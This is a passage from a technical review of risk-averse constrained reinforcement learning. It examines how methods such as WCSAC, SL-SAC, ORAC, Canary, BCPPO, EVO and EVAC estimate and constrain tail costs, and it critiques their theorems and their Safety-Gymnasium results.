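All this work on blindness concerns tail *objectives* on reward. Blindness should be less of a problem with a tail constraint, because the reward gradient still uses every episode and only the cost gradient is limited to the tail. But a heavy penalty on predicted tail cost can also keep an agent from trying the route it needs, as has happened with methods that predict cost instead of sampling it.

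### Critics that predict the spread of cost

Sampling methods need complete episodes and usually discard each one after a single update. A critic is a network that predicts the future cost of taking a given action in a given state. It can learn from single steps, and many algorithms store and reuse those steps. An ordinary critic predicts only the mean future cost, so a tail constraint needs a distributional critic, which predicts the distribution of that cost.

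Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, or WCSAC (2021), is a frequent point of comparison in this field. As Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) explain in *BCPPO*, it models future cost as Gaussian, the familiar bell curve. The critic then has to predict only a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, because the CVaR of a Gaussian has a simple formula:

CVaR_α = μ + σ · φ(z) / α

Here z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve there. At α = 0.1, z is 1.28 and the formula becomes μ + 1.755σ. A mean of 30 with a standard deviation of 10 gives a CVaR of about 47.6. The multiplier on σ rises slowly as the tail gets smaller, to 2.06 at α = 0.05 and 2.67 at α = 0.01.

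The formula is smooth and takes little compute, but its accuracy depends on how close the cost distribution is to normal. The policy with zero cost in 90% of episodes and a cost of 100 in the rest has a mean cost of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. The formula gives a CVaR of 63, but the true value is 100, so the policy would appear to satisfy a limit of 70. The formula can also overestimate CVaR. If a policy's cost is 0 or 20 with equal probability, the formula gives 27.6, more than the cost of any episode.

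Quantile critics predict many quantiles of the cost distribution, so they don't need to assume its shape. The average of the predictions in the top fraction α is the CVaR estimate. The training loss weights errors differently depending on their direction. For the quantile at u = 0.9, a prediction that is too low has a weight of 0.9 and one that is too high has a weight of 0.1. The expected loss is lowest when 10% of outcomes lie above the prediction, which is the definition of that quantile. Training normally compares each prediction with the cost of one step plus the critic's own prediction for the next state, so the critic can learn before an episode ends.

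Bad episodes are still scarce, though. Only one outcome in 100 lies above the quantile at u = 0.99, so the predictions that matter most for a small tail are learned from the least data. Another remedy is to fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a curve from extreme value theory, to the few worst costs. Greenberg and colleagues also report that blindness to success affects distributional methods.

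### Checking the critic against real episodes

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) bounds the error in CVaR that results from errors in the critic's predicted quantiles. If the root-mean-square error of those quantiles is δ, the error in CVaR is at most δ/√α. With δ = 5, this bound is 15.8 at α = 0.1 and 50 at α = 0.01. To be certain of meeting a limit of 25, training would have to aim for 9.2 at α = 0.1, and no target would be low enough at α = 0.01.

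Keswani and colleagues did not apply this margin in their experiments. They argue that the bound is a worst case, that nobody can compute δ without knowing the true distribution, and that the critic's training loss fell quickly to a low value. The last argument is weak because the loss compares the critic with targets that contain its own predictions, so a critic can have a low loss and still be wrong about the tail.

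WCSAC adjusts the multiplier λ using the critic's estimate of the risk. If the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too small and violations continue. SL-SAC guards against this by adjusting λ using the CVaR of total costs from recent episodes. For the λ update, this also avoids the error of averaging state-wise CVaRs. The policy step still relies on the critic, because episode totals don't show which action to change.

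The "Langevin" in SL-SAC's name refers to the random noise it adds when updating its three pairs of reward critics. The noise keeps the critics from all settling on the same, possibly poor, solution. Keswani and colleagues also tried it on the cost critic, but left it out because it made the cost estimates less stable.

SL-SAC was tested on ten tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five training runs per task. It had the lowest mean cost on seven tasks, including one tie with WCSAC. On the four-legged running task, it earned a reward of 3,104 at a mean cost of 3.6, compared with 2,846 and 10.6 for WCSAC. These results are less informative about tail costs than the method's design suggests, because the main comparison gives mean costs but no CVaR, and training used α = 0.5, which counts the worse half of all episodes as the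 tail. In a separate test, lowering α from 1 to 0.2 reduced the mean cost while the reward remained competitive.

### Optimistic exploration

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu et al., 2025) adapts the guarded maze to a tail constraint. The short route costs 2 if the guard is absent and 20 if present, the long route always costs 4, and the budget is 5 at α = 0.05. The guard is present in 15% of episodes, so the short route has a mean cost of 4.7, which satisfies a mean constraint. But its CVaR is 20, so only the long route meets the tail constraint.

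McCarthy and colleagues trained each algorithm ten times. An ordinary Lagrangian method always chose the short route, which its constraint on mean cost allows. WCSAC found the long route in 60% of runs, but in only 30% when the guard was present in 10% of episodes. In the failed runs they describe, WCSAC took neither route. They attribute this to a critic that overestimates the cost of the long route. The agent therefore avoids that route and never collects the data that would correct the estimate.

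Their remedy, ORAC, separates the policy that collects data from the policy being trained. It trains several critics from different starting points and treats their disagreement as a measure of what they have not yet learned. When collecting data, the agent assumes the best within that uncertainty:

optimistic reward = average prediction + β_R × disagreement

optimistic cost quantile = average prediction − β_C × disagreement

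The constants β_R and β_C set the degree of optimism. ORAC computes CVaR from the optimistic quantiles, so it remains averse to risks that the critics agree on. It then shifts each action a limited distance towards higher optimistic reward and lower optimistic tail cost. At each step, the weight on cost is λ plus the optimistic tail cost minus the budget, or 0 if that is negative. The trained policy still learns from the unmodified critics, as in WCSAC.

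ORAC found the long route in all ten runs with the guard at 15% and in eight of ten at 10%. However, McCarthy and colleagues had to place a small bonus in one corner to draw agents towards it, because the maze was difficult.

The gains were smaller on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a budget of 10. At α = 0.25, ORAC had a CVaR of 10.0 and a reward of 32.8 on the easier task, compared with 10.6 and 32.1 for WCSAC. Both exceeded the budget on the harder task, with CVaRs of 12.7 for ORAC and 11.4 for WCSAC. The spread between runs was several units, larger than any of these differences. In a simulation of heating and cooling a building through power cuts, both methods met the limit, and ORAC's losses in reward were about 8% smaller. Tetteh and Fleming later independently tested an adaptation of ORAC that also trains the quantile critics more often on costly steps, which addresses the shortage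 of such data more directly.

Optimism about cost leads the agent to deliberately visit places that might be dangerous. McCarthy and colleagues say that ORAC, like WCSAC, does not guarantee safety during exploration and is meant only to produce a safe policy at deployment.

### Replacing the tail with a bound

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid estimating the tail at all. Their algorithm, Canary, enforces a chance constraint, P(C > d) ≤ α, using only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of an episode's cost. WCSAC uses the same two numbers but has to assume a bell curve. Canary relies on Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a finite variance. For any positive gap x,

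P(C − μ ≥ x) ≤ σ² / (σ² + x²)

Setting x to d − μ, the distance from the mean to the budget, turns the left side into the probability of reaching or exceeding the budget. That probability is certain to be at most α if the right side is:

σ² / (σ² + (d − μ)²) ≤ α

Multiplying out and collecting the σ² terms gives (1 − α)σ² ≤ α(d − μ)², or

σ ≤ (d − μ) · √(α / (1 − α))

For a permitted probability of 2%, the square root is exactly 1/7. If the budget is 100 and the mean cost is 30, the standard deviation may therefore be at most 10, one seventh of the gap of 70. Under a Gaussian model, the limit would be about 34.

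No bound based only on the mean and variance can be tighter. A policy that costs 100 in 2% of episodes and about 28.6 in the others has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, so it is exactly at the limit. Tangri and Calliess also point out that the constraint is equivalent to a limit on the worst CVaR among all distributions with that mean and variance. A policy that satisfies it therefore satisfies both the chance constraint and the CVaR constraint at the same α. The reverse does not hold, and Canary rules out many safe policies.

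To use the bound in training, Canary must attribute the variance to individual actions. The variance follows from the mean and the average of C², and C² splits into one term per step (leaving out discounting):

C² = Σ (c_t² + 2 y_t c_t)

where c_t is the cost of step t and y_t is the cost accumulated before it. With two steps that cost 3 and 4, the terms are 9 and 16 + 24, which add up to 49, or 7². The second term depends on the past, so Canary adds the accumulated cost to the state.

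Each update then keeps the new policy close to the old one, as in an earlier algorithm called Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). If no nearby policy has a mean cost within the budget, the update lowers the mean cost as far as it can. If a nearby policy can meet the budget but not the Cantelli limit, the update reduces the violation of that limit. It optimizes for reward only when both can be met. Tangri and Calliess prove a worst-case bound on how far one ordinary update can violate the constraint. The bound does not account for estimation errors, and it grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1. Their experiments used a discount factor of 1, so the bound gives no guarantee for them.

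### Why the estimates stay stable

A training algorithm cares about error relative to the size of the thing it estimates, because an error of 0.01 is trivial for a probability of 0.5 and ruinous for one of 0.005. Tangri and Calliess therefore compare relative variances, meaning the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. A relative variance of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 10%. They analyse three ways to estimate the constraint and its gradient from N episodes:

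| What the algorithm measures | Episodes that contribute | Relative variance, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each episode exceeds the budget | those over budget, a fraction p | 1/(pN) |
| CVaR | the worst fraction α | 1/(αN) |
| Mean and variance, for Cantelli's inequality | those with any cost, a fraction f | 1/(fN) |

If a policy exceeds the budget in 1% of episodes under a limit of 2%, a batch of 1,000 episodes, all with some cost, gives the three methods 10, 20 and 1,000 useful episodes. If the limit is tightened to 0.1% and the policy exceeds the budget in 0.05% of episodes, the expected number of useful episodes per batch falls to 0.5 for the first method and 1 for the second, but stays at 1,000 for Canary. Similarly, in a test on a small grid world, the measured relative variance rose for the first two methods as the limit tightened but stayed flat for Canary.

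This advantage depends on a dense cost signal. Energy use or motor strain adds some cost in every episode, so f is 1. If only collisions add cost, and they happen in 1% of episodes, f is 0.01 and Canary has 10 useful episodes out of 1,000, the same number as the other methods. Many of the harms that motivate tail constraints are similarly rare.

The analysis also assumes that the costs are not too uneven, which matters as much as their density. A policy might cost 10 in nearly every episode and 10,000 in one out of 1,000. Its cost signal is dense, but almost all its variance comes from the rare episode, and a batch of 100 misses that episode nine times out of ten. When that happens, Canary would estimate a variance near zero and classify the policy as safe. Its estimates are stable when ordinary episodes carry information about the spread of costs. Ordinary episodes carry this information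 for a robot whose energy use varies, but not for a rare failure unlike anything else in the data.

### What Canary achieves and gives up

Tangri and Calliess compared Canary with four other algorithms at α = 0.02, training each 30 times on three tasks. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs forward on a limited battery, and the cost is the effort of its movements. In PointGoal, a robot drives to targets past hazardous areas. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid, and each visit to an icy tile costs 1. The table gives the violation rate over the second half of training, the share of runs in which that rate was at most 2%, and the reward.

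| Algorithm | EcoAnt (budget 150) | PointGoal (budget 100) | IcyLake (budget 5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2%; 100% of runs; reward 81 | 1.1%; 87%; 4.0 | 1.6%; 87%; 0.67 |
| CVaR limit with distributional critic | 3.8%; 0%; 123 | 1.5%; 87%; 6.4 | 2.0%; 53%; 0.93 |
| CVaR limit with Lagrangian | 4.8%; 3%; 48 | 4.5%; 47%; 7.3 | 35.4%; 0%; 1.0 |
| CPO, counting violations | 3.0%; 0%; 203 | 6.0%; 0%; 12.1 | 4.1%; 7%; 0.96 |
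| No constraint | 69.4%; 0%; 1,321 | 51.2%; 0%; 69.0 | 30.8%; 0%; 1.0 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate on every task, and its rate fluctuated least. Its clearest success was on EcoAnt, the task with a cost at every step, where only one run of any other algorithm met the limit. On PointGoal, the CVaR method with a distributional critic was just as reliable and earned more reward, although the difference is not much larger than its standard error. On IcyLake, Canary was safer but earned over a quarter less reward than the CVaR method.

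Most of the reward lost on EcoAnt and PointGoal comes from the constraint itself. The unconstrained policy earned 69.0 on PointGoal but went over budget in half its episodes, and no constrained method earned more than 12.1. Canary could in principle have earned more on EcoAnt by using more of its allowance, since it went over budget only a tenth as often as it was allowed to.

Canary met the 2% limit without fully meeting its own constraint. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every run ended with a standard deviation somewhat above what Cantelli's inequality allows. Most runs were still safe because the real cost distributions were less extreme than the worst case used to derive the bound.

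The same experiments show how much a Gaussian can underestimate the risk of going over budget. After training, the budget was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean cost on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. A Gaussian would put the probability of exceeding it at around one in a billion and one in ten million, but the actual rates were 2 million and 30,000 times higher. Tangri and Calliess use this result to criticise WCSAC's Gaussian assumption, though they didn't test WCSAC itself. The error is largest far out in the tail, where a Gaussian falls off very fast. At α = 0.1, the level in the example where the formula gave 63 instead of 100, the error is far smaller but can still be large enough to hide a violation.

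### Penalising what the critics disagree about

BCPPO, from Hou and colleagues, keeps the usual constraint on mean cost and adds a penalty for uncertainty about that cost. It trains five cost critics, each on a random 80% of the data at every update, and measures uncertainty as the standard deviation of their predictions for each action. These predictions tend to differ more where data are sparse, so the penalty steers the policy away from actions whose cost is poorly known.

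The "B" stands for Louis Bachelier, whose 1900 option-pricing formula gives the expected amount by which a Gaussian quantity exceeds a threshold. Hou and colleagues set the threshold a fixed number of standard deviations above the critics' average prediction. The average then cancels, and the formula reduces to the critics' disagreement multiplied by a constant, which is about 0.0145 with their settings. They acknowledge that penalising the disagreement directly with a matching weight would be the same algorithm.

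BCPPO doesn't limit tail cost, because its five critics can all estimate an action's average cost at 10 even though the action costs 100 one time in ten. Hou and colleagues state that disagreement between the critics is neither a tail probability nor a guaranteed error bound. They did confirm that it responds to missing data. After they deleted some training data and retrained the critics, disagreement identified the deleted data better when it formed a region than when the same amount was deleted without that structure.

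The main experiment compared BCPPO with six other algorithms on five simulated tasks, with five runs of each algorithm per task, or 175 runs in all. The researchers replaced the tasks' usual costs with a small cost for effort plus an occasional spike. No other algorithm had both a higher mean reward and a lower mean CVaR than BCPPO on any task. On a box-pushing task, BCPPO had the highest mean reward and the lowest mean CVaR, at 0.198 against 0.282 for the next lowest.

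This result is modest, because an algorithm can avoid being beaten on both reward and tail cost at once while doing poorly on one of them. On the one-legged hopping task, for example, BCPPO earned a reward of 773, while a standard Lagrangian method earned 3,498 at a higher tail cost. Only three of the 30 comparisons with rivals had confidence intervals that favoured BCPPO on both reward and CVaR. Each CVaR figure was also rough, because Hou and colleagues evaluated each policy in 20 episodes. At α = 0.05, the "average of the worst 5%" was therefore the cost of the single worst episode.

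It is also unclear what caused the improvement. Removing the disagreement penalty had mixed effects across three tasks. But turning off a rule that stops the multiplier's controller from accumulating error while the multiplier is at its limit raised the average CVaR on all three. The penalty also acts only when λ is above zero, which happened in 0.1% of the recorded updates on the four-legged task, so for nearly all of training on that task, BCPPO was ordinary reinforcement learning with no pressure on cost.

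## Can extreme value theory estimate a tail from a few bad episodes?

Only one of 100 recorded episodes falls in the worst 1%, so any direct estimate of that tail rests on a single episode. But perhaps 20 of the 100 were moderately bad. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, extends the pattern among moderately bad outcomes to the very bad ones. Statisticians use it to estimate, for example, the rainfall a city should expect once in a century, and several research groups have built it into reinforcement learning to compensate for having few bad episodes.

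### A curve for the excesses

To apply the theory, choose a threshold u, set aside every episode that cost u or less, and subtract u from the cost of each remaining episode. The results are called excesses. Under the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, which dates from the 1970s, the distribution of the excesses approaches a generalized Pareto distribution as u rises towards the highest possible cost. This is a family of curves with two parameters:

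P(C − u > x, given that C > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the size of a typical excess, in units of cost, and the shape ξ sets how quickly larger excesses become rare. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and very large costs remain possible. If ξ = 0, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ), which falls off much faster. If ξ is negative, no excess can be larger than σ/|ξ|.

If the excesses over u follow this curve exactly, so do the excesses over any higher threshold v, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, call this property threshold stability. It is what permits extrapolation, because a curve fitted to moderate excesses then also describes the extreme ones. If a fraction p of episodes cost more than u, the cost that only a smaller fraction α exceed is

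VaR_α(C) ≈ u + (σ/ξ) · ((p/α)^ξ − 1)

Suppose the threshold is 15, a fifth of episodes exceed it, and σ is 5. For the worst 1%, p/α is 20. If the shape ξ is 0.2, then 20^0.2 is 1.82 and the estimate is 15 + 25 × 0.82, or about 35.5. If ξ is 0.5, the estimate is 15 + 10 × 3.47, or about 49.7. The same fit also gives CVaR if ξ is below 1, but CVaR is even more sensitive to ξ.

| Shape ξ | VaR at α = 0.01 | CVaR at α = 0.01 | Highest possible cost |
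|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 26.3 | 28.6 | 40 |
| 0 | 30.0 | 35.0 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 35.5 | 46.9 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 49.7 | 94.4 | no limit |

The theorem assumes that the costs are independent draws from one fixed distribution and applies only if the threshold is high enough. It covers most of the smooth distributions in common use, but not the 90/10 policy, whose bad episodes all cost exactly 100. Those episodes all exceed a given threshold by the same amount, so no values of σ and ξ describe the excesses. Like Canary's variance estimate, a curve fitted to ordinary episodes contains no information about a rare accident unlike any of them.

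### How many excesses are enough?

Belzile and Davison review more than 40 ways of choosing the threshold. A threshold that is too high leaves few excesses and noisy estimates, while one that is too low lets ordinary outcomes shape the curve, which may then extrapolate badly. They advise against keeping a fixed share of the data, since the share should shrink as the sample grows, and suggest a practical minimum of about 20 excesses.

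Twenty excesses are enough to fit a curve but too few to determine its shape parameter, ξ, precisely. In large samples, the standard error of ξ is (1 + ξ)/√N for N excesses, or 0.27 for 20 excesses and a true ξ of 0.2. The estimates of 35.5 and 49.7 above come from values of ξ only 0.3 apart, so 20 excesses are barely enough to distinguish them. Reducing the standard error to 0.03 would take 1,600 excesses, or 8,000 episodes if a fifth of episodes exceed the threshold.

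The extrapolated cost can be more stable than the estimated shape ξ, because errors in ξ and the scale σ partly cancel. Belzile and Davison found this with summer rainfall in Padua, where the estimated shape varied with the threshold but the estimated 100-year rainfall level hardly changed. However, they had data from 3,311 rainy days.

Small samples also cause bias. The usual way to fit the curve is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed excesses most probable. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) reports simulations with 20 to 50 observations per sample in which the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ was biased, even though the data came from the family of curves being fitted. *Analytical Conjugate Priors for Subclasses of Generalized Pareto Distributions* (2023) cites an older finding that the fitting procedure sometimes fails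 to converge when excesses are few or ξ is negative.

### How EVO builds its constraint

*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents EVO, a constrained algorithm that uses the generalized Pareto distribution. Like Canary, EVO builds on CPO and keeps each new policy close to the old one.

EVO begins each round by running the current policy and setting a boundary at its mean cost. It then fits σ and ξ to the costs above the boundary by maximum likelihood, and extrapolates to a higher quantile that Gao and colleagues call the risk boundary:

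risk boundary = mean cost + (σ/ξ) · ((1 − νn/N)^(−ξ) − 1)

Here n is the number of sampled costs, N is the number above the boundary, and ν is the share of the distribution between the two boundaries. This is the VaR formula in different notation. In the example, N/n is 0.2 and ν must be 0.19 to reach the worst 1%, so the bracket 1 − νn/N is 0.05. The result is again 35.5 or 49.7, depending on ξ.

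The policy step maximizes reward while keeping the risk boundary within the budget d. The distance between the two boundaries acts as a safety margin. With ξ = 0.2 the margin is 20.5, so under a budget of 25 the mean cost would have to fall from 15 to 4.5. With ξ = 0.5 the margin is 34.7, which exceeds the budget, so no policy could comply until a later fit produced a smaller margin. A normal estimation error in ξ with 20 excesses can therefore determine whether any policy satisfies the constraint.

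Gao and colleagues write the EVO update with a fixed margin, so only the mean cost depends on the new policy's actions. The tail therefore affects how far EVO must reduce the mean cost, but unlike the CVaR gradient of Tamar and colleagues, the update does not identify the actions that cause the worst episodes.

EVO addresses the shortage of extreme samples in two further ways. It fits another curve to unusually high rewards and gives each stored sample a priority equal to the sum of its quantile levels on the reward and cost curves. A sample at levels 0.9 and 0.95 has a priority of 1.85, so EVO replays it about nine times as often as a sample with a priority of 0.2. EVO also reuses costs recorded under earlier policies when it fits the curves, after adjusting them for the change in policy.

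### What the experiments measured

Gao and colleagues tested EVO on eight simulated tasks. In four navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a simple robot or a small car heads for a goal or drives in a circle while avoiding forbidden areas. In the other four, which use the MuJoCo physics simulator, robots with various bodies move forward under a speed limit. They trained each algorithm for 10 million steps with six random seeds and a cost limit of 25.

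EVO's average cost quickly fell within the limit on the navigation tasks and stayed there. On the speed-limit tasks, the untrained policy was already within the limit, and EVO's average cost stayed within it throughout training. EVO earned about as much reward as CPO, except on one navigation task, where CPO earned more but exceeded the limit. WCSAC clearly exceeded the limit on two tasks.

These learning curves show average cost, so they can't show whether EVO controlled the tail. Gao and colleagues measured the share of training episodes that broke the constraint, but they reported it only within a score, average reward divided by that share. EVO had the best score on seven of the eight tasks. Its lead was clear on most navigation tasks but tiny on the speed-limit tasks. On one of these, it scored 0.233 against 0.231 for Sauté, an older method designed to keep every episode within budget.

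EVO was also tested with parts removed one at a time. With a constant margin instead of the fitted one, the policy still met the constraint but earned less reward. Performance also fell without priority replay, and the fitted curves varied more without the reused samples. These results suggest that an adaptive margin is useful, but they do not establish that it matches the real tail, because a margin of roughly the right size could produce the same results.

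Another test varied the number of samples in each fit. Ten were enough on one navigation task, while another needed more than 20 to meet the constraint consistently. Fitting took only seven to nine seconds of a training run lasting almost 12 hours. But a fit to a few samples may estimate the tail badly even if it leads to a low average cost. With ten excesses, the standard error of the shape parameter ξ is about 0.38 if the true value is 0.2.

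Gao and colleagues compared the fitted curves with training data using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and found that the generalized Pareto curve fitted better than a Gaussian. This statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative probability curves, so it is a weak test of the far tail. If a model puts the chance of a disaster at 0.1% and the true chance is 1%, the gap at that point is only 0.009.

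In their impact statement, Gao and colleagues expect EVO to lead to "safer and more efficient deployment of RL in real-world domains" and name language models, autonomous driving and robotics, but they did not test it in any of these domains. They describe the navigation tasks as a simplified version of autonomous driving, but the tasks have no roads or traffic, and all the robots were simulated.

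### What "zero violation" refers to

Gao and colleagues call EVO a "zero-constraint violation method". Their main theorem limits the mean cost of the policy after an update:

E[C] ≤ d − margin + 2γεD/(1 − γ)²

The last term is a worst-case allowance for the effect of one update on the mean cost. It contains the discount factor γ and the average distance D between the old and new policies' action probabilities. The remaining factor, ε, is the largest amount by which the new policy's choices change expected future cost in any state. If the margin is at least this large, the mean cost is certain to be within the budget.

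The theorem therefore guarantees only the ordinary mean constraint. Under a budget of 25, even the 90/10 policy counts as having zero violation, because its mean cost is 10.

Even this guarantee is hard to use. The experiments use a discount factor of 0.99, which makes the allowance 19,800 times εD. Their limit on the size of each update lets D reach about 0.07, so the allowance can be as large as 1,400ε. A margin covering every permitted update would fit within a budget of 25 only if ε were below 0.018, which is small compared with the cost of 1 for a single speeding step.

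The experiments did not fix the margin at the level the theorem requires. EVO raises ν when the mean cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below, much as a Lagrangian method adjusts its multiplier. In the example, a mean cost of 15 under a budget of 25 would lower ν. At ν = 0.1, the target is the worst 10% instead of the worst 1%, and the margin at ξ = 0.2 is 3.7 instead of 20.5. At ν = 0, the margin disappears and EVO enforces only the mean constraint. A designer therefore cannot configure EVO to keep the worst 1% of episodes within budget, because EVO adjusts the tail level based on the mean cost.

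In another theorem, Gao and colleagues conclude that EVO is less likely to exceed the budget than methods that constrain the mean. Their proof compares upper bounds on the two probabilities, which does not establish that the actual probability is lower for EVO. It also evaluates the fitted curve at the mean cost, although the curve describes excesses over the mean. In the example with ξ = 0.2, this would put 9.5% of episodes above the boundary instead of the actual 20%.

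The claim of lower variance has a similar weakness. In the example, the theorem puts the variance of EVO's estimate of the worst 1% at about a fifth of a direct estimate's, given the same number of samples N. But only a fifth of the episodes are excesses, and if EVO's N counts only those, its variance rises to 96% of the direct estimate's. Fitting a curve can still help, because every excess contributes to both parameters, but this theorem does not quantify that benefit.

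### Old costs, changing policies and bounded costs

EVO reuses a cost recorded under an earlier policy by multiplying it by the recorded action's probability under the new policy, divided by that action's probability under the old one. This preserves the mean cost but generally not the tail of the cost distribution.

Suppose one action has a cost of 100 and another has a cost of 0. The old policy chose the costly action half the time, and the new policy chooses it 10% of the time. The ratio for the costly action is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so EVO turns each recorded cost of 100 into 20. Half of the adjusted costs are then 20 and half are 0, which gives the correct mean of 10. But the new policy's CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100, and the adjusted costs give 20. EVO's adjustment would therefore make a policy that is becoming safer look much safer than it is. The standard correction leaves the cost at 100 and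 gives that sample a weight of 0.2 in the fit, which preserves the whole distribution. For the cost of a whole episode, the weight would also have to combine the ratios of all its actions, but EVO uses the ratio for only one action.

Reusing costs from earlier episodes also makes it less plausible that they all come from a single distribution. The policy changes at every update, so the pooled costs come from several policies, and a curve fitted before an update describes the tail of the old policy. Small updates reduce this mismatch, though even a small change in behaviour can have a large effect on rare events.

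The costs in these tasks are also bounded. A robot that incurs a cost of at most 1 per step cannot have a discounted total above 100 when γ is 0.99. If the theorem applies to a bounded cost, the limiting ξ cannot be positive. A fit at a moderate threshold may still give a positive ξ and describe the data well over the range that matters, but it fails when extrapolated too far. In the example with ξ = 0.5, the formula predicts impossible costs above 100 for any tail smaller than about 0.2% of episodes.

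Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the curve may fit poorly when extreme costs are not much larger than normal ones, because the theorem requires a high threshold. They suggest exaggerating the difference with a nonlinear transformation before fitting. Raising the threshold would address the cause more directly, because the mean is a low threshold by the standards of the field. In a symmetric distribution, half of all episodes exceed it.

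### Fitting the tail of a critic

An earlier algorithm, EVAC, shows how much the threshold can matter. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes EVAC, which starts from a distributional critic that predicts the quantiles of future reward. It flips the sign so that bad outcomes are high, keeps the critic's predictions up to the 96th percentile, and replaces the rest with a generalized Pareto curve that has separate values of σ and ξ for each situation and action. The policy then minimises the CVaR of the worst 5%. This is a tail objective rather than a tail constraint, because EVAC has no cost budget.

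In EVAC's main tests, exceeding a speed or tilt limit led to a large penalty only 5% of the time. EVAC's simulated running robot exceeded the speed limit in 2.9% of steps, compared with 17% to 41% for three methods without the fitted tail. EVAC also exceeded the limit least often on a hopping robot and a walking robot, but it earned the least reward on both. It predicted the distribution of returns much more accurately than the other methods did. This is more direct evidence about the fit than EVO's learning curves, but it concerns the whole distribution and not only the tail. The rates of exceeding the limits are rough because they come from five trained agents per method that each completed one episode.

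When Somavaji NS and colleagues lowered the threshold on the running task from the 96th to the 90th percentile, the share of steps over the limit rose from 2.9% to 35%. They attribute this to a worse approximation at the lower threshold. The comparison is hard to interpret because the result varied widely between agents and the measured CVaR of reward improved. Still, changing the threshold affected failures more than switching between EVAC and some competing methods.

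EVAC also fits its curve to the high quantiles that the critic predicts, not to recorded outcomes. The curve can smooth noise in those predictions, but it cannot correct them if the critic's training data did not include the rare event.

### Fits with thousands of episodes

Work in finance has used far more data for each fit. In *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024) trained a policy to hedge a financial option, which means trading to offset possible losses on it. They simulated 1,000 or 10,000 price histories for each update. Their algorithm tests 20 candidate thresholds, from the 79th to the 98th percentile of losses, to find the lowest one above which the curve fits acceptably. If none passes, it averages the worst observed losses instead.

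At α = 0.001, this method came much closer to the best hedging strategy than averaging alone did, especially with only 1,000 histories, of which just one belongs to the worst 0.1%. Neither method settled on exactly the best strategy, because both estimates are biased in finite samples. The policy had only one parameter, because the algorithm needed a separate set of simulations for each one.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, removed that restriction by computing the gradient for all the parameters of a neural network at once. They prove that their CVaR estimate converges to the true value if the excesses follow a generalized Pareto distribution exactly, and they stress that passing a test of fit does not show that they do. They estimate ξ from the mean and variance of the excesses, which Davar and colleagues had found more stable than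 maximum likelihood. This estimate is always below 0.5, so it is too low for the heaviest tails.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained one hedging policy with the fitted tail and another with the ordinary CVaR estimate, both at α = 0.001. On 100,000 new price histories, the two performed almost identically, with worst losses of 49 and 50. On 3,000 histories chosen from the most extreme 0.1% of market outcomes, the average loss was 10.0 with the fitted tail and 17.5 with the ordinary estimate. The advantage persisted when they reduced the training set from 400,000 histories to 50,000, about 50 of which fall in the worst 0.1%. They caution that the improvement in extreme markets does not imply an equal reduction in overall risk.

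## Do tail constraints work across simulated control tasks?

Most researchers who propose a tail constraint for robots test it in Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks. It contains two very different kinds of task with the same maximum episode length and the same usual budget. Researchers can therefore run a modest test of whether a method that controls the tail on one kind of task also controls it on the other.

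### Hazards and speed limits

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a collection of tasks built on the MuJoCo physics simulator. In the navigation tasks, a robot moves around an open area and earns reward by reaching goals, pressing buttons or pushing a box to a target. Some areas are hazards, and every step inside one adds to the cost. Some tasks add fragile vases or moving obstacles. Each task is named after its robot, job and difficulty. In PointGoal1, for example, Point, a simple robot that can turn and drive, heads for one goal after another among eight hazards. The simulator draws a new layout for every episode.

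In the locomotion tasks, a simulated robot runs forward under a speed limit. Hopper has one leg, HalfCheetah and Walker2d have two, and Ant has four. Reward rises with speed, and each time step above the limit adds 1 to the cost. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page, the limit is half the top speed the robot reached after a million steps of ordinary reinforcement learning.

In both families, the usual budget lets a robot be unsafe for about 25 of every 1,000 steps, or 2.5% of the time. But the danger differs in a way that affects the tail. A running robot can learn one gait just below the speed limit and repeat it in every episode, while a navigating robot faces a new layout each time, sometimes with a hazard between it and the goal.

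The difference already shows in the average costs. Ji and colleagues tested eight constrained algorithms and concluded that all eight met the mean budget on the speed-limit tasks, although their detailed results contain four exceptions among 48 combinations of algorithm and task. In their main comparison of 20 navigation tasks, the average cost exceeded the budget in 87 of 160 combinations.

### Inferring the tail from the mean

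These figures are averages over ten evaluation episodes for each trained policy, and most later papers also report only mean cost. Keswani and colleagues reported only the mean even though SL-SAC trains on CVaR. McCarthy and colleagues are an exception, but they measured cost in the worst half and the worst quarter of episodes, on modified 400-step tasks.

CVaR at α = 0.1 is at most ten times the mean, so any policy with an average cost of 2.5 or less was tail-safe in the episodes measured. Five of the 48 speed-limit results of Ji and colleagues meet this condition. The two on HalfCheetah kept 44% and 48% of an unconstrained policy's reward, about as much as a limit of half the top speed allows.

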